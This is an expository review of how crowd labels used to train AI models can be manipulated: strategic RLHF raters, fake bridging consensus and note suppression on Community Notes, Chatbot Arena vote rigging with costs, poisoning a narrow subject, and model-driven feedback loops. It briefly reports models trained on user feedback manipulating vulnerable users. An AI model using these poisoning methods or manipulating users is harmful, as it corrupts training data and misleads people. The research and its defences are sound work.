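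In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that methods designed for raters with different preferences have similar problems. In one of their examples, restated here for a chatbot's answers, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. A method that maximises the raters' total satisfaction chooses A, which gives them 1 in total. But if the first rater pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity, the method chooses B, so the first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

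Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best possible result. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. With 100 raters, following one of them could please that person and nobody else. The theorem is much less worrying for factual claims with only two possible labels, since a majority vote between two options is already strategyproof.

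Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that raters judge answers by adding up scores for known features, and that the model can vary those features independently. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. The method also loses some accuracy. Part of that loss falls as more raters join, but another part grows unless each rater also supplies more comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits what raters can gain by lying rather than ruling out any gain, on the grounds that strict strategyproofness is usually too restrictive.

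These guarantees apply to one rater acting alone. If 40 colluders join 100 honest raters and all report the lowest possible score, the overall median falls to about the 30th percentile of the honest raters' scores.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied a different approach, *random dictatorship*, in which the system picks a rater at random for each question and answers as that rater would. Raters gain nothing by lying, because a rater's report matters only when the system picks that rater. They proved that one model can usually reproduce these results on average by varying its answers. In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable benefit, because a majority with a weak preference can override a minority with a strong one. On four real datasets, covering kidney allocation,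 food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited fraction of it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if raters always answer consistently, the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and the model gives each answer as often as raters chose it. Kleine Buening and colleagues reached a different conclusion because the methods they criticised look for the answer that does best by a single measure, either the raters' total satisfaction or the satisfaction of the worst-off rater, so raters can gain by misreporting. Reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards high-reward answers, so Kleine Buening and colleagues' more pessimistic analysis is probably closer to practice.

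For factual claims, random dictatorship loses the main benefit of having a crowd. The table assumes a large crowd whose honest members are right 70% of the time.

| Dishonest share | Majority vote is right | A randomly chosen rater is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost always | 70% of the time |
| 20% | almost always | 56% of the time |
| 30% | almost never | 49% of the time |

Random choice degrades gradually, while majority voting works almost perfectly until the attackers pass 29% and then fails completely. A developer who is confident attackers are well below that level is better off with majority voting. Above 29%, random choice is wrong about half the time, so neither rule produces labels worth training on.

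## Measured manipulation of rating systems and of the models trained on them

The thresholds above come from simplified votes, but researchers have also tested rules that platforms actually use. They either add simulated ratings to copies of real data or simulate the whole crowd, then measure whether dishonest raters can change a crowd label. An attack that changes a label can still leave a model trained on it almost unchanged, so the effect on the model is a separate question.

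### Imitating agreement between opponents

The bridging rule in Community Notes uses only past ratings to infer which users usually disagree with each other. A group could therefore control accounts that seem to be on opposite sides and have them all support the same note. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) call the result *synthetic consensus* and measured how easily it could change a note's label. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and the lead author was an intern there.

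The study used X's public data up to January 2025, with about 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. It looked at notes less than two weeks old, because X fixes a note's status after that. For each note, it estimated how many added ratings would raise the note's intercept above the usual threshold of 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings.

| Notes with an intercept below | Attackers with moderate viewpoints | Attackers with any viewpoint |
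|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rejected as not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The headline figure of 10.7% assumes that attackers can occupy any viewpoint found among real users. In the team's simulation, however, 100 dishonest accounts reached only the more moderate positions, so the 7.0% figure is better supported.

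Most of the weakness is in the middle of the range. The figures in the right-hand column imply that about 20% of notes in the second-lowest quarter could pass, compared with 1% in the lowest quarter and none of the clearly rejected notes. A handful of accounts can therefore get an undecided note to pass, but not one that people on both sides dislike.

Accurate notes can also have low intercepts. The 51 notes that correctly debunked the Los Angeles vote-count claim never reached the threshold. Some of the notes in the 10.7% are probably accurate and deserved to appear, so the figure measures how easily a small group can change a label, not how many falsehoods it could get displayed.

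The analysis also showed that rating a note "not helpful" can occasionally raise its score. The intercept is the height of a fitted line midway between the two sides, and an extreme rating at one end can tilt the line enough to raise its middle. Selvam and colleagues call this flaw arguably undesirable, which seems too mild.

These results apply only to the core algorithm, running on a fixed set of ratings. As further safeguards, X looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement hardly helps, since the attackers already have accounts on both sides, but the search for similar accounts should make it harder to use the same group repeatedly. A newly displayed note also attracts more ratings, which can take it down again. On the other hand, the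 team's search added one rating at a time and may have missed combinations that need fewer ratings. The team never manipulated notes on the live site, so 10.7% is not an estimate of the share of weak notes that attackers could get X to display.

### Checking the score against solicited ratings

Contributors can rate any note they like, so a group can use all its accounts to rate the same note. X also asks contributors for ratings, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. As part of this research, X deployed a defence called *population sample filtering*, which recalculates a note's score using only these requested ratings. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't display the note.

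Suppose a note scores 0.42 from all raters but only 0.15 from those X asked to rate it. The difference suggests that its supporters sought it out, because a note with broad support should get similar scores from both groups.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note without this defence could cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for ten cheap phone plans, since X requires a verified phone number for each account. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, a group would need about 1,000 accounts to expect ten requests, which raises the cost to about $3,000. These numbers come from a simple cost model with an illustrative sampling rate and don't measure how well the deployed filter works.

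The filter could also hold back good notes. A score based on fewer ratings is noisier, so the two scores will sometimes differ by chance. People who answer notifications may have different opinions from those who find notes while browsing. The filter only blocks notes, so it can't help a good note that dishonest raters have voted down.

### Keeping good notes hidden

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied attempts to suppress notes. They simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, assigning each note a true level of helpfulness. They generated about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters as real ratings are on X, and ran them through X's published code. Because they had set the true values, they could count the code's mistakes, which nobody can do directly with real notes.

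Even when every rater was honest, the rule missed roughly 30–40% of helpful notes when ratings were as sparse as X's. It missed only 1.3% in a small test where every rater rated every note.

The researchers then added bad raters, who marked down notes that were helpful enough to display. When these raters did so indiscriminately, the system hid every helpful note and displayed only unhelpful ones once they made up about 12% of the crowd. The bad raters didn't need to coordinate. When they targeted only notes with one political slant, they had to make up about 20% of the crowd to hide all of those notes, and notes with the opposite slant were unaffected.

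The abstract gives a range of 5–20% for suppressing targeted notes. The lower figures come from extreme conditions, such as a highly polarized crowd or one where people rate notes from only one side.

X's filter for unreliable raters drops people who disagree too often with the provisional labels. It worked well against small numbers of bad raters but failed when they made up about 12% of raters, because by then they had changed the provisional labels used to judge them. Any rater weight based on agreement has the same problem.

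Even "a small minority" of raters can be many people. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000. A campaign would struggle to manage that many accounts, although a political movement might have that many sincere supporters who vote down the other side's notes. But the simulation distributed bad raters across notes at random. A group that chooses its targets would need far fewer, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many raters it would take to hide a single note. Selvam and colleagues point out that attackers could also use their approach to push a displayed note below the threshold.

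The simulated saboteurs also judged perfectly which notes deserved to appear, whereas real ones would make mistakes. Still, suppression may be harder to notice than promotion, because roughly 85% of notes never get a verdict anyway. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%. A platform could use such a drop as a warning only if it could tell which notes belonged to the targeted group. The attack also makes the estimated slants less accurate, so Truong and colleagues recommend an independent way of classifying notes.

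The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, relied on this research in March 2026. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that coordinated networks could use notes for manipulation, and that AI tools will make large numbers of accounts easier to run. It recommends that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks. This is an expert assessment, and the Board made no measurements of its own. Meta told the Board that it had detected no gaming of its programme, but this is only slightly reassuring because attackers had few notes to target. Meta had published only about 900 in the first six months, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*.

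### Giving consistent raters more influence

The bridging rule adjusts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint but otherwise lets everyone count equally. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose adding a rater weight $\rho_u$ to the formula:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The weight $\rho_u$ measures how strongly a person's ratings rise and fall with the notes' estimated quality, after the formula accounts for leniency and viewpoint. Someone who votes purely by party or at random should get a low weight. X's existing rule is the special case where every $\rho_u$ is 1.

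Goyal and colleagues found that trusting the raters whose ratings are easiest to predict gives too much weight to strict partisans, because they are very predictable. In X's data, weights calculated this way rose sharply with political extremity.

The team fitted the new formula to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The least consistent 1% of raters got weights below 0.48, and the most consistent 1% got weights above 1.45. To check whether these differences were real, the team split each rater's ratings into two random halves and estimated consistency in each. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for raters with at least 500 ratings but only 0.41 overall, so the weights of occasional raters are mostly noise.

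On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the weighted rule needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the ordinary rule's accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the same rule's later estimate, so a rule that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also score well. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested weighting on synthetic data, where the quality of each note was known. When 30% of the raters were bad, weighting reduced the average squared error by about a quarter. It gave a good rater more weight than a bad one about 95% of the time.

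Weighting helped less against coordinated attacks. The team simulated 100 groups of 10 to 80 like-minded raters, each voting down popular notes from the other side. Weighting reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8–39%. A 39% reduction in the squared change is only about a 22% reduction in the typical change. The simulated attackers were real accounts with long rating histories, and many had presumably earned normal weights before the attack. The bad raters in the synthetic test were much easier to catch because they behaved badly all the time.

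Goyal and colleagues accept that a rater could build up weight by rating honestly and then misuse it, and that a large enough group could change the quality estimates themselves. The weights also can't correct mistakes that people on both sides share, and a rater who avoids those mistakes would lose influence.

### Votes on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which many reward models also use. The votes record which answer users prefer, not which is true. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a reason to cheat, and researchers have studied the site closely.

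Anonymity offered little protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker could recognize a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulated copy of the site, moving the second-ranked model to first place took about 700 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took about 3,100. Because most comparisons don't involve the chosen model, the attacker would have had to ask about 45,000 questions in the first case and 206,000 in the second. Limiting how often someone can use the site is therefore a sensible defence.

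*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could need much less activity. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote on any pair of models slightly affects the other models' scores. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

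These numbers are small partly because the competing models are so close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first. Those are the votes with the most effect, so removing votes at random would matter less. But if three votes in 100,000 can decide first place, the top two models are practically tied, and swapping them barely changes their scores. A reward model learns from differences in scores, so the same manipulation might hardly affect it.

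When the first of these studies came out in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. It already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and tests to tell humans from bots.

### From a moved label to a changed model

All of these studies measure changes to labels, scores or rankings, but none measures the effect on a trained model, which would require comparing a model trained on manipulated labels with one trained on clean labels. Deliberately corrupting training data is called *data poisoning*, and its effect depends heavily on which labels the attacker changes.

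Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 notes, each labelled by whether X displayed it, and a group changes 12 of the labels.

| Where the 12 moved labels are | Share of all labels moved | Share moved on the targeted subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered across many subjects | 0.12% | very small |
| Among 20 notes about one local election | 0.12% | 60% |

Scattered errors should make almost no difference. The network that learned to read digits still performed well when half its labels were random. In the second case, though, most of the examples about the election are labeled wrongly, so a model could learn to prefer false notes about it. This isn't certain, because a language model's pretraining data might have included the real results, or the model might have learned from other elections that links to official counts are a good sign.

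A developer could easily miss the damage. Only 0.2% of the notes are about this election, so even a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on a test with a representative mix of notes. To reveal the damage, the test would need extra notes about the election, with labels checked against the official count.

Moving the 12 labels would cost about $370 at $30.50 per note, assuming all 12 notes were already close to the threshold. With the 1% sampling described above, it would cost about $36,000. A well-funded campaign could still afford that, but it would also have to manage thousands of accounts without X noticing.

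The type of training data also determines which defences apply. A model trained on display decisions benefits from all of X's safeguards. A model trained on individual ratings, like the network in Supernotes that predicts how different people will rate a note, doesn't benefit unless the developer filters the ratings separately. Without that filtering, accounts with misleading histories could teach the model that one side likes notes it actually rejects. Individual ratings are therefore easier to corrupt than display decisions, but each one has much less effect on the model. Supernotes used 2.1 million ratings, so ten dishonest ones would have had a negligible effect on the network as a whole.

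Feedback from chatbot users can influence a model more directly, as the GPT-4o update showed, although OpenAI did not blame dishonest users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models manipulated only the vulnerable users. This effect was narrower than a new false belief that appears in the model's answers to every user.

None of the studies of Community Notes and Chatbot Arena documents a manipulated crowd label that changed a deployed model. The Polymarket vote on the Ukraine mineral deal may have been manipulated, and user ratings partly caused a change in GPT-4o after it was deployed, but neither case is known to involve both a manipulated label and a changed model. The lack of an example is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because outsiders rarely know which labels a company used, and an attack on one narrow subject could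 easily go unnoticed.

### What the defences cost

Most defences make rating slower, reveal less to the public or reduce some people's influence.

| Defence | Speed | Openness | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with solicited ratings | May delay some good notes | No loss | Excludes nobody |
| Require more ratings or a higher score | Slower, with fewer notes displayed | No loss | Excludes nobody |
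| Give consistent raters more weight | Faster in tests | No loss | Some count about half as much |
| Discount accounts that rate alike | Little effect | No loss | May exclude honest people who agree |
| Check phone numbers or account age | Delays new raters | No loss | Excludes people who can't pass |
| Add tests to block automated rating | Slower | No loss | Discourages some people |
| Keep the code and ratings secret | Little effect | Large loss | Excludes nobody |

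X publishes its code, and it publishes its ratings after 48 hours. This helps attackers estimate how the algorithm will treat an account, but it also let researchers find the weakness, and X has since added a defence to its public code. The Oversight Board received no comparable data from Meta, only some general figures in confidence, and couldn't tell whether Meta's safeguards were adequate. Meta says it plans to publish similar data. Outside scrutiny seems worth the extra risk, particularly for a system that needs the trust of people on both sides.

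Phone checks won't stop a determined group when a plan costs $3, and stricter identity checks exclude some honest people. Meta requires an account more than six months old and admits contributors from its waiting list gradually and at random. These rules make it hard to assemble a group quickly, but they don't stop members who are willing to wait or have already been admitted.

Comparing ratings with solicited ones looks like the best of these options for a platform, because it makes attacks harder without excluding anyone. Weighting by consistency could complement it and may even save time. However, no published study has tested the two together, and the evidence for consistency weights comes entirely from simulations and past data.

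A developer collecting training data can use slower defences than a platform can. The developer can wait two weeks until X locks a note's status, require more ratings than X does, and discard any label that depends on a few suspicious accounts. But these filters would probably remove more labels on elections than on scams, as dropping undecided notes does. The developer would still need trusted labels on elections to replace those removed and to check those that remain.

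## When the model influences the labels it learns from

Filtering out suspicious accounts protects a developer from other people's interference, but the model itself can also affect its training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on crowd labels, releases it, collects new ratings and trains it again. If the released model affected the new ratings, there is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's outputs change the labels on which it later trains. This can happen in at least five ways:

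1. The model writes what people rate.
2. Raters see the model's answer before they give their own.
3. Raters ask a model what to answer.
4. The system counts the model as one of the raters.
5. The system publishes a verdict, which changes how people rate afterwards.

When the model writes what people rate, the training data can be distorted even if every rater is careful and independent. X's AI writer, for example, gets ratings only on the notes it submits. If an early version learns that election notes get low ratings and stops writing them, raters never see a better one, and later training has no examples that could reverse this. The other four routes change the ratings themselves.

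### Retraining until nothing changes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general mathematical framework for such loops. In this framework, a prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, the parameters of the model in use. The model's average loss on the data that result from its own use is its *performative risk*:

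$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means choosing the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other model fits the data it produces any better.

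Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must curve upwards steeply enough around its minimum (strong convexity), with $\gamma$ measuring the curvature. Small changes in the data or the parameters must cause only small changes in the slope of the loss (smoothness), with $\beta$ limiting how fast the slope changes. Finally, $\varepsilon$, which measures how strongly the data react when the model changes, must be less than $\gamma/\beta$. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee disappears if any condition fails. The losses used to train large language models aren't convex, so the theorem is only a rough guide for them.

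Retraining can remove a model's initial error even when the model influences its raters. Suppose a model predicts what share of people will call a false claim true, and 30% would if they didn't see the prediction. Half of the raters see it and follow it, so if the prediction is 90%, then 90% of them call the claim true. If the model starts at 90%, the next round of ratings averages 60%, halfway between 30% and 90%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 60%, then 45%, then 37.5%. The error halves each round, so the prediction approaches 30%.

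If people react against a model's predictions, retraining may never make those predictions stable. An app that predicts a traffic jam may send drivers elsewhere, leaving the road clear. After retraining, the app predicts a clear road, and the drivers come back and cause a jam.

Even when retraining settles, the resulting model can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem right because everyone nearby repeats them. The paper constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In one version, the model is a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, its performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, and each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75. A model that starts at 1 has the lowest possible risk, −0.25. Retraining then moves it towards zero, where the risk is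 highest. Each new model fits the latest data better than the old one did, but using it changes the data in a way that raises the risk.

Miller and colleagues recommend that developers anticipate how a model will change the data and minimise the performative risk directly. This approach makes sense for a bank that wants fewer defaults. With crowd labels it could be harmful, because the loss measures disagreement with the crowd, and a model can reduce that disagreement by changing raters' minds.

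In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and predicting it makes it somewhat more likely. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. But predicting 83% gives the lowest performative risk, even though it raises the actual chance to only 77%. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable.

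### Raters who copy the model's verdict

In the example where the error faded, raters followed a percentage. If they copy a yes-or-no verdict instead, the error can become permanent.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. A large crowd then rates every claim. Some raters copy the model, and the rest judge independently, with a 70% chance of being right about each claim. On the 200 claims the model got wrong, the copiers all vote for the same false answer, just as colluding raters would. The model's errors become the crowd labels once more than about 29% of raters copy it, the same threshold worked out earlier for dishonest raters.

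| Raters who copy | Votes for the right answer when the model is wrong | Crowd labels that are right | Crowd labels that match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1,000 | 800 |
| 20% | 56% | 1,000 | 800 |
| 40% | 42% | 800 | 1,000 |

With 20% copying, the crowd label is still right on the 200 claims the model got wrong, so retraining can correct them. With 40% copying, the model already matches every label, so retraining preserves all 200 errors. The model is at a stable point with zero loss, so minimising the performative risk directly wouldn't help either.

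Agreement between the model and the crowd has risen from 80% to 100%. The model's accuracy is still 80%, and the crowd's has fallen from 100% to 80%. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the model was now perfect.

Copying makes a rater more accurate, since the model is right 80% of the time and an independent rater only 70%. A developer who tested individual raters against trusted labels would therefore conclude that the copiers were better. Under the Nitzan–Paroush rule, a copier's vote would have a weight of 1.39 and an independent rater's 0.85, which would lower the share of copiers needed to preserve the model's errors from 29% to about 20%. Copying is understandable when the model is more reliable than the rater, but the crowd is useful only if enough raters judge independently.

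The same process can also protect correct answers. In the sugar example, suppose 80% of people believe the myth but the model starts with the right answer. If no raters copy the model, retraining pushes it towards the myth. If 40% copy it, the right answer wins with 52% of the votes: 40% from the copiers and 12% from the other raters. So the loop helps on claims where the model is right and most people are wrong, but the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which claims those are.

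### Seeing the answer first

Many companies have a model propose labels and ask people to approve or correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this arrangement with 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, but they were more confident. They often accepted the suggestions, and their labels, taken together, moved closer to the model's.

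The experimenters then used the assisted labels to evaluate a model. On some labels, its F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher than with labels from people who worked without suggestions. Since the tasks were subjective, the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. But the score rose because the labels had changed, without any improvement in the model.

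*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments using tasks with known answers. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half the groups were more sad on average, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of new groups as sad.

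The classifier amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its bias was also about 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it labelled every picture "sad". This is expected, because if the pictures don't help predict the labels, always giving the more common answer is the most accurate strategy. A small bias among careless raters can therefore become a large one in the model.

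A new group of 50 people then judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer each time and could change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. People who saw another person's answer instead changed theirs only 11% of the time. People who saw a person's answers labelled as an AI's changed theirs 32% of the time, so the label "AI" accounted for much of the influence.

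The new group's first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for each face, also shifted over time. They said "sad" about 50% of the time before seeing any of the classifier's output, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. The experiment ended without retraining the classifier on the new answers, so it shows both halves of the loop but not what happens when the loop repeats.

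Accurate systems, by contrast, improved people's judgments. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with one that overestimated by about 25 points made them overestimate too. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking raters whether a model affected their answers is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

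### Raters with chatbots, and chatbots as raters

Raters can also consult a model without telling anyone. Veselovsky and colleagues found in 2023 that crowd workers were using generative AI to do tasks meant for people. In response, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which collected labels through Amazon Mechanical Turk, disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut on its rating page. It still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%). Common reasons included missing explanations and obvious copying and pasting. Many of these workers may just have been careless, so the figure doesn't measure how many used a chatbot.

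Blocking copy and paste is a weak defence now that raters can give a chatbot a photograph of the screen. It's also hard to know how common chatbot use is, because raters paid for their own judgment have a reason to hide it, and a click on "true" or "false" leaves no writing style to analyse. If many raters ask the same chatbot, their labels all come from one source, as in the earlier copying example. If that chatbot is also the model being trained, it learns from its own answers.

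Other systems openly give the model a vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system that sorts product names from shop receipts so that statisticians can measure inflation. People vote on whether a product belongs in a category. Each rater starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted verdict and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. Once a model passes a quality check, it votes under the same rules, and the system later retrains it on the resulting labels.

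Suppose the model has reached the maximum weight of 2 and misjudges a product. Three new raters, each with a weight of 1 and a 70% chance of being right, also vote. Without the model, their majority would be wrong 22% of the time. With it, the correct label wins only if all three raters are right, so the label is wrong 66% of the time. When the wrong label wins, anyone who voted correctly loses weight for disagreeing with it.

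A bad model may keep its weight when each item gets few votes. Beskorovainyi simulated the weighting rule with 12 raters, including two who were right no more than half the time. With seven votes per item, the median weight of those two fell to 0.4. With three, it ended at 1.9, just below the maximum, probably because the verdicts used to judge them were often wrong. Simulated experts usually reached the maximum weight, but so did mediocre raters.

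Beskorovainyi warns that the model could reinforce its own errors, and suggests limiting its weight and having only people vote on a fixed share of products. In the example above, limiting the model's weight to 1 would reduce wrong labels from 66% to 22%. Another 44% of votes would be ties, which go to a person to decide. The simulation didn't include a model among the voters, so neither the risk nor the remedies have been measured. The next section covers the extreme case, in which the model's own votes provide the whole reward.

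### After a note appears

People can keep rating a Community Note after X displays it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes and about 35 million ratings up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes, but 13,202 of these (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to.

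In the study, notes received 39.3% more ratings in the four hours after they first appeared than in the four hours before. The increase was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that stayed.

Most of the new ratings were favourable, but raters also became more divided. Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to identify people who usually agreed or disagreed with the note's writer. After the note was displayed, the balance of positive over negative ratings rose among those who usually agreed and fell among those who usually disagreed. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period, but a bridging rule can give such a group a lot of influence.

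To estimate that influence, the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opponents gave after a note was displayed. Estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality.

That conclusion seems too strong. Removing the harshest raters would raise a note's score even if their complaints were justified, and nobody checked whether the missing notes were accurate. The researchers do have some evidence, since the opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. But some notes cross the display threshold because of a lucky run of early ratings, and their scores would tend to fall afterward even if display had no effect on anyone.

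Some of the disappearances are probably corrections, because displaying a note puts it in front of many more people, a few of whom may know that it's wrong. This kind of loop helps, since publishing the verdict attracts independent raters who can fix it. The loop does harm when the published verdict persuades raters to agree with it.

A developer therefore has to decide when to collect the labels. One who recorded each note as helpful when X first displayed it would have collected 13,202 labels that X later withdrew. Waiting until X locks the status avoids this, but the final label then includes any partisan reaction to the display. A developer who keeps the ratings from before and after display separate can at least examine the notes where the two disagree.

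### Can a whole population get stuck?

A popular chatbot might also change what people believe before they rate anything, and then learn those beliefs from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave an entire population confident in a false belief.

In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users make their own noisy observations but also listen to the AI, which learns only from them. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. If $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each user and $\lambda_2$ is how much each user trusts the AI, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, the group becomes stuck on a false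 value when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

Above this threshold, early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross it.

How easily lock-in happens depends on how the AI combines people's views. If it averages them, each of the 100 users gets a hundredth of the weight, and lock-in happens only if $\lambda_2$ is above 1, which means users trust the AI more than themselves. Real models also learn from sources other than their current users, such as old books and experiments. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such influences could prevent lock-in and that it's unclear how they would interact with the loop.

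In one simulation, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on a fairly extreme view. But the same model also played the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's own tendencies.

The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models, and measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. On their main measure, diversity began to fall faster at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, although the result for one version depended on the measure used. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically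 significant. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The researchers aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might also raise a narrower range of subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for, without changing their minds. The study didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate, so it is at most weak evidence that crowd labels are getting worse.

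### Keeping some ratings independent

The cheapest remedy is to have raters answer before they see the model's answer. In the crowd-worker experiment, suggestions didn't save any time, so hiding them might add very little to labeling costs. Answering first stops raters from copying the model's answer on that item, but Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up the classifier's bias even though they always answered first. Raters who have spent months reviewing a model's output may no longer be independent of it. A developer could recruit some raters who have never worked with the model, although people who haven't used any chatbot may now be hard to find.

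Another option is to let only people rate, as X does and as the proposal for reinforcement learning from community feedback recommends. This keeps the model from rating directly, but people can still ask a chatbot how to rate. It also doesn't change what the model writes or how people react to published verdicts.

Developers should also record how the model could have influenced each label. A rating tool can log whether a person saw a suggestion, whether a model wrote the text and whether a verdict was already public. These records are most useful if the developer hides the model's answer from a random group of raters. In the 1,000-claim example, raters who can't see the model's answers agree with them 62% of the time. If 40% of the raters who can see them copy, that group agrees with the model 77% of the time. The developer can estimate from these two figures that about 40% are copying,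 without knowing any correct answers. However, the log can't record whether a rater used a chatbot on their phone, and if raters in both groups do, the comparison will underestimate the copying.

None of these methods shows whether the model was right in the first place. To find out, the developer needs new trusted labels, including on claims where the model and the crowd agree. Disagreements look like the most likely mistakes, but with 40% copying in the example there are none, so experts who checked only disagreements would miss all 200 errors. Fifty claims chosen at random would include about ten of those errors.

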